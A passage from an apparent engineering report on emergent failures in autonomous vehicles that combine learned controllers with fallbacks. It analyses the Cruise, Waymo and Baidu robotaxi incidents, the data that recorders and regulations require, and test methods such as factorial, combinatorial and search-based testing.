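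Cruise had designed the pull-over as the safe response, since a car that stays in its lane after a minor scrape may cause a second accident. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, traced the decision to three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. In hazard analysis terms, the manoeuvre was correct for the situation in the car's process model, but the model didn't match the actual situation.

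Because of these errors, the case is not a pure emergent failure. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it described a software defect. The NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that the car could attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response".

Removing the fallback would have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact. Coverage measures only prevented accidents, so it would not show this harm.

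A designer could require more certainty before the car moves again. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm of moving in that case, and $B$ the expected harm of blocking the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if

$$pH < B, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < B/H.$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. A perception system that has just lost track of a pedestrian can't establish that the chance is that low. On a fast road at night, blocking the lane is much worse, and staying put may be the wrong choice.

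The public account of the case comes largely from reports that Cruise commissioned. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. This is a reason for caution mainly about what the reports say of the companies' conduct. The technical findings call for less caution because they reflect poorly on Cruise and agree with its recall.

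### Waymo and the power cut of December 2025

Two years after the Cruise car wrongly moved, many driverless taxis in the same city stood still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

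Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but did not at first say how many had got stuck. Figures it later gave the California regulator appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on, and in the other 64 or so someone had to fetch it. A summary of a later hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, apparently because it counts stops as cars.

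The long stops were the main problem for the city's emergency services. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant to resolve such problems, but the blackout overloaded both it and the team answering the cars.

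Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Waymo stopped taking passengers at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Empty cars can still block lanes, and some cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

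Of the three road cases, this one comes closest to an emergent failure. In Waymo's account, no car malfunctioned and the staff answered requests as intended, but too slowly. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and saw no fault in the cars' software. If the cars had not asked for confirmation, many would presumably have driven on, as they did at thousands of other dark signals.

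This verdict is weaker because nobody has published how many of the unconfirmed crossings would have been dangerous, and Waymo has not published how quickly its staff are supposed to respond. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks. If some cars stopped because they lost their connection, a component had failed after all.

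### A fallback that works for one car but not for a thousand

A remote employee can help any single car, but the cars share these employees. The average number of operators busy at once is

$$b = N\,r\,s,$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles, $r$ the number of requests per vehicle per hour, and $s$ the time each request takes, in hours. The following numbers are invented. If 1,000 vehicles each send one two-minute request in 10 hours, they keep $1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2/60 \approx 3.3$ operators busy. If each sends 10 requests an hour, they need 333.

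If the company employs ten operators, three times the average need, only about one request in 400 has to wait on a normal day, when requests arrive independently. Suppose a power failure then makes every car need help after every four minutes of driving. Ten operators can answer 300 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one answer every 200 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, spends two on the request and waits for the other 194. At any moment, about 20 cars are driving, operators are helping 10, and 970 are waiting in the road.

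A test with one car would not reveal the problem, even in a real blackout, because an operator would answer at once and the car would lose two minutes at each request. A month of normal service with all 1,000 cars would not reveal it either. The calculation that set the number of operators at ten assumes that cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it together. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that shut down both of Ariane's reference systems, although here it can happen without any component breaking.

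The company could hire 333 operators, but almost all of them would be idle on a normal day. It could also let a car proceed if nobody answers within 30 seconds. That keeps traffic moving, but if the confirmation prevents accidents, the timeout removes this protection when it is most needed. The remaining option is to make the cars send fewer requests. Ten operators can handle 0.3 requests per car per hour, so the cars would have to resolve 97% of the blackout's requests without an operator.

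Waymo chose to reduce requests and began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. But according to the SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have more capacity. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate whether another blackout would have the same result.

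### More stoppages in 2026

In another mass stoppage, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on roads across Wuhan, China, from 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, some of them on an expressway (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said 100 or more taxis were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were trapped on elevated roads for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Other vehicles hit several of the stopped taxis, but police reported no injuries.

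Police spoke only of a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the taxis lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" rule and made them stop where they were. One passenger said customer service had blamed the network, which fits this explanation, but it is not an official finding. As late as September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor the changes it had made, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

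If the reported cause is right, the Wuhan stoppage began with a failed connection, and each car then carried out its fallback as designed. Stopping on the spot may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but on an expressway the stopped car is an obstacle, like the wall in the earlier example. A driver approaching at 20 m/s needs 70 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s². A hundred such obstacles appeared within a short time. 凤凰网 reported that the in-car emergency button and phone brought no effective help. At least one passenger did reach customer service, who told them to get out.

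The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for highly automated vehicles (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). By late July it was issuing them again (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In the meantime, officials had finished drafting a mandatory safety standard that requires a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This would address the failures in both Wuhan and San Francisco, but it again relies on the onboard software, whose limits were the reason for remote help. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly outlying districts with simpler traffic.

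In another San Francisco jam, on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A stationary car still has to power its computers and sensors, so waiting is safe only while the battery lasts. Once the battery is empty, no remote operator can move the car, and a recovery crew has to, even if a few seconds of remote help might have ended the stop earlier.

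Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November over how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The recall has no stated connection with the blackout. But police also had to direct traffic at major intersections on the night of the blackout, so a car that crosses dark signals more decisively also has to recognise when an officer is directing traffic.

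### Events that never become cases

The blackout is a rare case in which outside records can be compared with Waymo's own logs. San Francisco recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, while Waymo logged 1,593 long stops over roughly the same period, almost 40 times as many. According to the SFMTA, the city recorded fewer because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and many stops never led to a call. The city recorded six incidents on an ordinary Saturday a week earlier, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many stops occurred that day.

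Successful takeovers are even harder to find. The Tempe operator's three-second response is public only because she failed to respond 19 minutes later. To estimate how often a human fallback works, an engineer would need a record of every occasion when one had to act, including the successes. The published cases are almost all failures, so a success rate calculated from them would be near zero, which is obviously wrong. An engineer also can't tell from them whether a fallback saves more people than it harms, because nobody investigates the collisions that a system such as Volvo's emergency braking may have prevented, even if there were many.

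Accidents that a safeguard causes can also be recorded as ordinary rear-end collisions. From September 2016 to March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of those drivers may have been careless and others may have hit a car that braked for no visible reason, but a crash report that lists only who hit whom doesn't distinguish between the two.

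Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Cruise reported its collision to regulators, but in early communications it told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. It did not mention that the car had then dragged her, which was the only part of the accident that the fallback caused.

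## What has to be recorded

When a driverless car is hit from behind, an investigator checking whether it braked for no reason has to find out which controller was in command, what the other would have done, why control switched between them, and whether it should have. Each question needs different data, and engineers have to decide in advance what to record.

| Question | What the recorder has to store |
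|---|---|
| Who was in command? | The state of the switch, the command it passed on, and the measured position of the actuators |
| What would the other controller have done? | The commands that both controllers proposed in every cycle |
| Why did the switch act? | The monitor's inputs, its safety margin and threshold, and the time each part took to compute |
| Was it right? | An independent measurement of the true state |

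The state of the switch alone doesn't prove which controller was in command, because the selected command may never arrive. In the Airbus A340 that lost two engines, the computer in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them. Recording the measured position of a valve or brake would reveal such a failure.

The recorder should store the safety margin as a number, such as the distance left before the car can no longer stop. An alarm alone looks the same whether the car was ten centimetres or ten metres past the threshold. If a neural network supplies the monitor's inputs, Zheng and colleagues would also have the network report how uncertain it is, what evidence it used and whether it is working in a degraded state.

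All these channels need timestamps from a shared clock. If the fallback's clock is 0.1 seconds behind, a brake command issued 0.05 seconds after the alarm appears in the log 0.05 seconds before the alarm, as if the fallback had acted unprompted. The log must also include the version of each controller and of the monitor. Coverage can change with every retraining, so takeovers from different versions shouldn't be combined in the same statistic.

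### The wingman's recorder

Hobbs and colleagues list data loss as a separate hazard in their study of the neural-network wingman. The purpose of a test flight is to collect data, so if the data are lost, the pilots have to take the same risks again.

In their design, the recorder receives three signals: the position reports of both aircraft, the network's inputs and outputs, and the filter's inputs, outputs and on-off state. From these an engineer can calculate how much the filter changed each command, but can't tell directly whether the pilot or the network was flying. The list of signals includes no connection to the recorder from the switch, the envelope monitor or the pilot's controls. The team also require all data to be recorded, and one requirement specifically covers the switch, so a system with only the listed connections would not meet their own requirements.

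The team also have to check whether the network, the filter and the switch each have enough time in a cycle both to run and to send their data. If the system cannot record the data, it must alert the pilot or the test engineer.

### How much data, and how often

Storage is not a serious obstacle for these signals. Fifty signals of eight bytes each, recorded 100 times a second, produce

$$50 \times 8 \times 100 \times 3600 = 144{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

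or 144 megabytes, an hour. A single high-definition camera produces more than that every second if nothing compresses its images. A recorder can therefore keep the signals from every journey and save images only around selected events.

Sampling too slowly can hide rapid switching or make it look slow. Suppose the switch chatters, going from the learned controller to the fallback and back exactly ten times a second. A log that samples once a second records the same point of the cycle every time, so it shows one controller in command throughout. At 10.1 cycles a second, each sample falls a tenth of a cycle later than the last, and the log shows a change of controller every five seconds.

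If the two controllers share the time equally, each is in control for 0.05 seconds at a time, so the recorder has to sample more than 20 times a second to catch every change. It can also write an entry with the time in milliseconds whenever the switch changes. This takes little memory and shows chattering at any speed.

### Measures

Engineers can calculate six measures from these channels:

| Measure | Definition |
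|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Takeovers per hour or per kilometre |
| False interventions | Share of takeovers in which the learned controller would have stayed safe by itself |
| Missed interventions | Share of the learned controller's accidents in which no takeover occurred |
| Time between switches | Intervals between changes of controller, above all the shortest |
| Margin after takeover | Smallest safety margin between the takeover and the return of control |
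| Disagreement | Difference between the two proposed commands, as a share of the actuator's range |

The intervention rate is the easiest to measure, but it is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the fallback takes over 200 times in 1,000 hours. In 180 cases the learned controller would have stayed safe, and in the other 20 it would have crashed. The fallback prevents 18 of those crashes, and another five crashes happen without a takeover. Then 90% of the interventions are false, and 20% of the necessary ones are missing. The fallback prevents 18 of 25 potential crashes, so its coverage is 72%. If retraining halves the intervention rate, the learned controller may have improved, or it may now create hazards that the monitor doesn't detect.

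An engineer can calculate the time between switches, the margin after takeover and the disagreement without deciding whether any takeover was necessary. These measures can also give early warning. If the margin shrinks from one software version to the next, the fallback is taking over later, even if nothing has crashed. The shortest time between switches shows whether the machine meets the dwell time that its stability proof assumes. A large disagreement at the moment of takeover means the actuators have far to travel, as when the nose wheel had to swing from 20 degrees right to 20 degrees left.

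### Running a controller without authority

To record both proposals in every cycle, engineers have to keep both controllers running and give only one of them authority. They can also run a safeguard without authority until they trust it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, in an earlier flight test called Have Raider, an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot had the main responsibility for avoiding them.

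Recording when the system would have taken over, without letting it do so, is a safe way to count false alarms. If the aircraft flew on safely without anyone stepping in, the takeover was unnecessary. But the record can't show whether the evasive manoeuvre would have worked. It can't show chattering either, because that occurs only if the fallback actually pushes the aircraft back across the boundary. The first takeover would also have changed the rest of the flight, so the record after that point doesn't show what would have happened with a working safeguard.

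The learned controller's proposals have the same weakness once a real fallback has taken over. For example, the car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s has a learned controller that brakes late but at 8 m/s². The fallback takes over in time to stop the car just short of the wall, braking at 5 m/s². At any speed $v$, the car still has $v^2/10$ metres left and the learned controller would need only $v^2/16$ to stop, so it never proposes to brake. It would have stopped the car by itself, but the log shows four seconds of proposals to keep driving, so the takeover seems to have prevented a crash.

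The two controllers' proposals are fully comparable only in the cycle when the takeover begins, because the learned controller brought the machine to that state. To find out what the learned controller would have done next, an engineer has to simulate it from that state. The recorder therefore has to save the complete state at every takeover, including the contents of the network's memory if it has any.

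### When the recorder interferes

Recording takes computing time, so it may change the behavior of a machine that has little to spare. In the test with the pendulum on a rotating arm, the slowest control cycle ended 24 microseconds before its deadline. If a recorder had added 25 microseconds to that cycle, the network's output would have been late. The monitor could then have switched to the fallback, and the log would have shown a takeover that the recorder caused.

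Recording data can change the controller's timing. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing the data from a separate processor, and they can check for it by comparing cycle times with the recorder on and off. If they remove the recorder after testing, they have to check the timing again, because the machine then differs slightly from the one they tested.

### An independent reference

A complete log can still support the wrong conclusion, because the machine's own sensor data may have been wrong. In the example of the lead aircraft's outdated position report, the recorder would receive the same report as the network and the filter, so the log would show a separation of zero followed by an evasive manoeuvre that appeared justified. If a chase aircraft accompanied the flight, its video would show that the two aircraft were 30 metres apart. Hobbs and colleagues treat the view from the cockpit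 as an independent source of truth, but unless a camera records it, the investigator has only the pilots' memory.

A car on a public road has no chase aircraft to observe it, and SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering society, notes that the automated system could be the only source of evidence about a collision. Engineers can sometimes identify an object from later images, because one that was unrecognisable at 60 metres may be obvious at 10. This is possible only if the camera captured the object and the recorder saved the images.

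### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Ordinary crash recorders save too little data to judge a takeover. Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that these recorders typically record only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no data. A takeover that prevents a collision also leaves no data.

UN Regulation 157, from the UN commission UNECE, requires more of cars that drive themselves on motorways. They must log an entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time, and the software version must be identifiable. For handovers, the entry also gives the reason, such as a system failure or an absent driver.

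An investigator can therefore usually establish which controller was in command. But the required entries don't include either controller's commands or the monitor's margin, so the investigator can't tell from them what the other controller would have done or whether an emergency manoeuvre was necessary.

The timestamps are also coarse, with a resolution of one second, and may be wrong by a second in either direction. In Tempe, the Uber software first planned to avoid the woman 1.5 seconds before the impact. If emergency manoeuvres chattered, the entries would show how many there were and in what order, but not the time between them. The regulation mentions 2,500 timestamps as the equivalent of six months' use. Chattering at ten entries a second would produce that many in just over four minutes, and once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

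The recorder is part of the switching logic, because the system is allowed to drive only while the recorder works. If the recorder fails, the system normally has to request that the driver take over, even if both controllers are working.

This version of the regulation dates from 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four later supplements. Only the first concerned the recorder, and it merely clarified the entry for an aborted lane change. According to the Council of the EU, the UN forum for vehicle rules might amend the regulation again in June 2026.

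### The new UN rules on automated driving

At that June meeting, the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the texts, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, which can then adopt all, part or none of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

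The new rules make recorded data more important. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the recorder, describe a device that adds detailed measurements over time to the simple entries. Either a collision or a fallback that the system starts itself can trigger these measurements, so the data would include takeovers that ended well.

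GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April correction that requires camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, and notes that the final version changed the recording specifications again. Seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, which began 5.6 seconds before the impact, but only the start of a two-minute stop in a blackout.

A recorder's triggers determine which failures leave detailed data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), associations of carmakers and suppliers argued in May that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles if the recorder has to keep months of data. They preferred to rely on detected collisions and a trigger linked to the restraint system. That would save memory, but it could miss sudden braking without a crash, which is the most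 obvious sign of a false intervention.

### The EU AI Act and US crash reports

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in operation. It doesn't set a sampling rate or mention a second controller. Under a postponement agreed in 2026, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but legislators must take it into account when they write those rules.

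The United States requires companies to report crashes instead of requiring a particular recorder. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current order, which the regulator plans to make a permanent regulation. The companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or a system that assists the driver with both steering and speed, was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash ten seconds after the driver took over therefore still counts. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days. Less serious crashes must be reported the following month, and only if they involved an automated driving system.

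NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions because of the extra work for companies. It also doesn't collect the distance each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate an accident rate or a monitor's coverage from the reports alone. The order would cover one of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout only if that stop contributed to a crash.

The order also exempts minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one, if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and none of the criteria for a serious crash applies. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which the automated car was standing still. But the exemption also covers cases in which the automated car brakes hard for a false alarm and the car behind dents its bumper.

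## Test designs for the combined system

Crash reports reach the regulator only after an accident, so to find an emergent failure earlier, engineers have to provoke it in a test. Their choice of tests limits which failures they can find. Zheng and colleagues point out that strong benchmark results for a single model don't establish that the complete system behaves correctly. The tests therefore have to run the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback together.

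### Changing several parts at once

Suppose engineers have retrained the learned controller and also written a new monitor. They drive all four combinations the same distance in a simulator and count the accidents:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 12 | 8 |
| New controller | 16 | 4 |

Engineers who change one part at a time never test the new controller with the new monitor. Starting from 12 accidents, they find that the new controller alone adds 4 and the new monitor alone removes 4, so they install only the monitor and end up with 8. If they added the two effects, they would predict 12 accidents with both changes, but the actual number is 4.

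The interaction effect measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is the effect of the new controller with the new monitor, minus its effect with the old one:

$$(4 - 8) - (16 - 12) = -8.$$

A factorial test covers every combination of component versions. If the controller, monitor and fallback each have an old and a new version, there are eight combinations, and the test can show whether the new controller and monitor work well together only with one of the fallbacks. "Switched off" can also count as a version. Without the monitor, Terrosi and colleagues' most trained controller crashed less often than an earlier one, but with the monitor it usually crashed more often, which is an interaction effect.

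If the four counts vary independently, the standard error of the interaction is about the square root of their sum, $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, so an effect of −8 could easily be chance. With 2.5 times as much driving at the same accident rates, the effect would be −20 with a standard error of 10, which is just about convincing. Running every combination through identical traffic usually removes some of this noise.

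The interaction also depends on whether engineers compare differences or ratios. If the counts were 12, 6, 6 and 3, each new part would halve the accidents regardless of the other part, but the formula would still give an interaction of +3. Engineers should therefore check the ratios as well. In the table, the new controller raises accidents by a third with the old monitor and halves them with the new one, so the interaction appears in both differences and ratios.

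Twelve factors with two values each have 4,096 combinations. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues tested only a carefully chosen fraction of the possible combinations. They simulated an unmanned rescue vessel searching for a ship in distress, and began with 16 runs that varied 12 factors, including wind speed, visibility and camera resolution. Six factors had an effect. The researchers then tried five values of each of six outside conditions, in 25 runs for each camera resolution. The vessel missed the ship once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one. The study took 259 tests, while testing every combination would have taken 52,315. According to Haugen and colleagues, changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have revealed none of the failures.

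With only 16 results, engineers can estimate at most 16 numbers. The average and the effects of the 12 individual factors account for 13, which leaves three for the 66 possible pairs of factors. The interaction of a pair can therefore look like the effect of a single factor. Haugen and colleagues expected interactions among three or more factors to be insignificant, but they found such interactions when they ran all 64 combinations around one problem area. Their vessel had no fallback controller. For a machine with one, engineers should test every combination of controller, monitor and fallback, and save runs by testing only some combinations of other factors, such as the weather.

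### Covering every pair of settings

With more factors, engineers can stop measuring each effect and just ensure that every combination of a few settings occurs in at least one test. Suppose a car test has ten factors with three levels each: the controller version, the monitor's threshold, the brake strength, the speed, the sensor delay, the road surface, the light, the slope, the load and the traffic. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ full combinations.

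Ten three-level factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 405 pairs of settings. Each test contains 45 of them, so a short list can cover them all. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) showed in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* that 12 tests can't cover all pairs for eight or more three-level factors. They also constructed a list of 45 tests that covers every triple of settings for 12 such factors. At least one of the twelfth factor's three levels occurs in no more than 15 of those tests, and the tests with that level must contain every pair of settings of the other 11 factors. The shortest list that covers all pairs for ten factors therefore has between 13 and 15 tests.

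| Test set for ten factors | Tests | Triples covered | Sets of four covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 15 | At most 56% | At most 19% |
| Every triple | 45 | All | At most 56% |
| Every set of four | 183 | All | All |
| Every combination | 59,049 | All | All |

There are 3,240 triples of settings and each test contains 120, so the 15 tests in the pairwise set cover at most 1,800 of them, or about 56%. If the car crashes only when the new controller, a slow sensor and a wet road occur together, these tests may well miss the failure.

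According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page of the US standards institute, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all involve no more than six. NIST therefore considers testing pairs of factors insufficient and recommends covering all combinations of four to six. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that ComOpT, a tool that uses combinatorial testing to generate traffic scenarios, found numerous failures in the driving system Apollo.

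NIST's rule comes from software with discrete conditions, but a controller's inputs are mostly continuous. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce each continuous factor to a finite set of values. If they choose speeds of 10, 15 and 20 m/s and the switch chatters only between 17 and 18, no list built from those speeds will reveal it. Haugen and colleagues found an extremely narrow failure. When they moved the factors by 0.08% of their ranges, the vessel still missed the ship in every run, but at 0.16% it found the ship every time. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore uses covering lists for discrete factors and an automated search for continuous ones.

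### Searching for failures

In an automated search, a program uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) applied such a search to SafeDrive, an industrial self-driving system with four functions: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. All four can command the brakes and the throttle, so an integration component decides which command goes through, much like a Simplex switch. Engineers at the manufacturer, IEE, had written two alternative sets of priority rules for this component.

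Each test is a list of numbers giving the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the fog density. The program simulates a group of tests, keeps those that come closest to a failure, recombines and alters their numbers, and repeats. In the full version, a test comes closer to a failure as it reaches a chosen branch of the integration component, makes that component override a function's command, and brings the car nearer to breaking a safety requirement.

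Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a failure only if the complete system broke a requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone. This is practically the same criterion as for an emergent failure. They ran each version of the search 20 times for 12 hours, with these average results:

| What guided the search | Failures, first rules | Failures, second rules |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of the code | 0.4 | 1.8 |
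| Branches and safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, safety requirements and overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search executed every branch of the integration component, so a team that stopped testing at 100% branch coverage could have missed most of these failures. The researchers showed IEE's experts four of the failures, chosen at random. The experts confirmed that the failures were new to them and caused by the interactions, and they found ways to change the rules. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* later addressed how to automate such repairs. Engineers would have to repeat the search after each repair, since a new priority rule can cause a new conflict.

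A program that looks only for failures may return absurd ones. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners who reviewed a similar search method found its scenarios hard to interpret and warned that they might be unrealistic. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues instead look for the most likely failure. Their method rewards the search program for causing a failure and penalizes it for every improbable event along the way.

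A search program looked for near-collisions in simulated encounters involving prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A near-collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Because the program was searching for near-collisions, these percentages don't measure how often they would happen in service. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 across almost six million randomly generated encounters.

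One of the near-collisions resembles the car that brakes too late. The system issued a climb instruction, and the simulated pilot responded after five seconds, as specified. During those seconds the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot's aircraft began its climb from below the other one. The system then reversed its instruction, but the pilot's second response delay left too little time to avoid the near-collision.

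Lee and colleagues also simulated two systems in parallel with the same random numbers and rewarded failures that occurred in one but not the other. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X led to a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39. ACAS X was safer overall, but it introduced new failures, partly because it alerts pilots later in order to avoid unnecessary alarms.

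An engineer could also use this comparison to find emergent failures directly. The engineer would simulate the complete car in one copy and the learned controller alone in the other, and reward the search program for finding crashes that occur only in the first. If the program finds none, there may be no such crashes, or it may have missed them.

### Disturbing the connections

Late or outdated data can cause failures even if every part computes correctly. Engineers can test for this with fault injection, in which they deliberately disturb a connection between two parts and observe the whole machine. A control diagram from the hazard analysis shows the connections. On each one, engineers can delay the data, repeat an old value, drop some messages or add noise.

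*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) includes a checklist that suggests further faults. An output may flip after a tiny change in the input, vary although the input stays the same, or arrive without a usable measure of its uncertainty. The checklist is for people working with AI, and in the paper's invented example, an air traffic controller receives landing-order recommendations that change frequently. The same fault between a network and a monitor could make the switch chatter.

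To find emergent failures, engineers should start with disturbances that the specification allows. If a car's specification permits data up to 0.2 seconds old and the car crashes when the data is 0.15 seconds old, no part has violated its specification.

A single run for each fault isn't enough. For example, the car whose monitor intervenes 52 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has 0.6 seconds for both the wait until the next check, which lasts up to 0.1 seconds, and the takeover. If an engineer stretches the takeover from 0.5 to 0.52 seconds, the car hits the wall only when the wait exceeds 0.08 seconds, which happens in one run out of five. The probability that five runs with random timing all pass is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The engineer should therefore repeat each fault at different points in the control cycle, or deliberately trigger it at the worst point. The tests should include constant errors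 as well as sudden ones, since a plausibility check can miss constant errors.

Engineers can also force takeovers at bad moments. They simulate an ordinary journey, save the complete state every 0.1 seconds and start the fallback from each saved state. One minute of driving provides 600 starting points. Some will be awkward, such as when the car is halfway through a lane change or the steering is turned the wrong way. If the fallback crashes from a state that the monitor considers recoverable, the recoverable set is wrong. Engineers can test the opposite handover by forcing control back to the learned controller.

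Delays can also combine with reversals. In one encounter that Lee and colleagues found, TCAS issued its instructions just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer again. TCAS reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded. When the pilots did respond, the aircraft crossed a third time and nearly collided. An engineer could repeat the encounter with shorter delays to find how quickly the pilots must respond for the reversal to work.

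### Simulating a whole fleet

Some failures occur only when several machines interact. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) test several automated vehicles together instead of one vehicle in predetermined traffic. Their method, EVITA, looks for simple scenarios that cause many different interactions, including dangerous ones that existing approaches overlook.

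Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X with three aircraft showed a failure that no number of tests with only two could have revealed. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with messages that determine which climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. They then all followed the same instruction, gained no vertical distance from each other and came too close. The developers already knew about this rare problem.

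Machines also interact through shared staff and networks. Arranged as a factorial test, the earlier example with ten remote operators gives these numbers of waiting cars:

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 cars | Almost none | 970 |

The effect comes almost entirely from combining a large fleet with a blackout, so the size of a trial matters. During the blackout, each car drives for four minutes and then needs an operator for two, so ten operators can just about serve 30 cars. A trial with 20 cars would go well even in a real blackout, but with 100 cars, 70 would be waiting for an operator at any moment.

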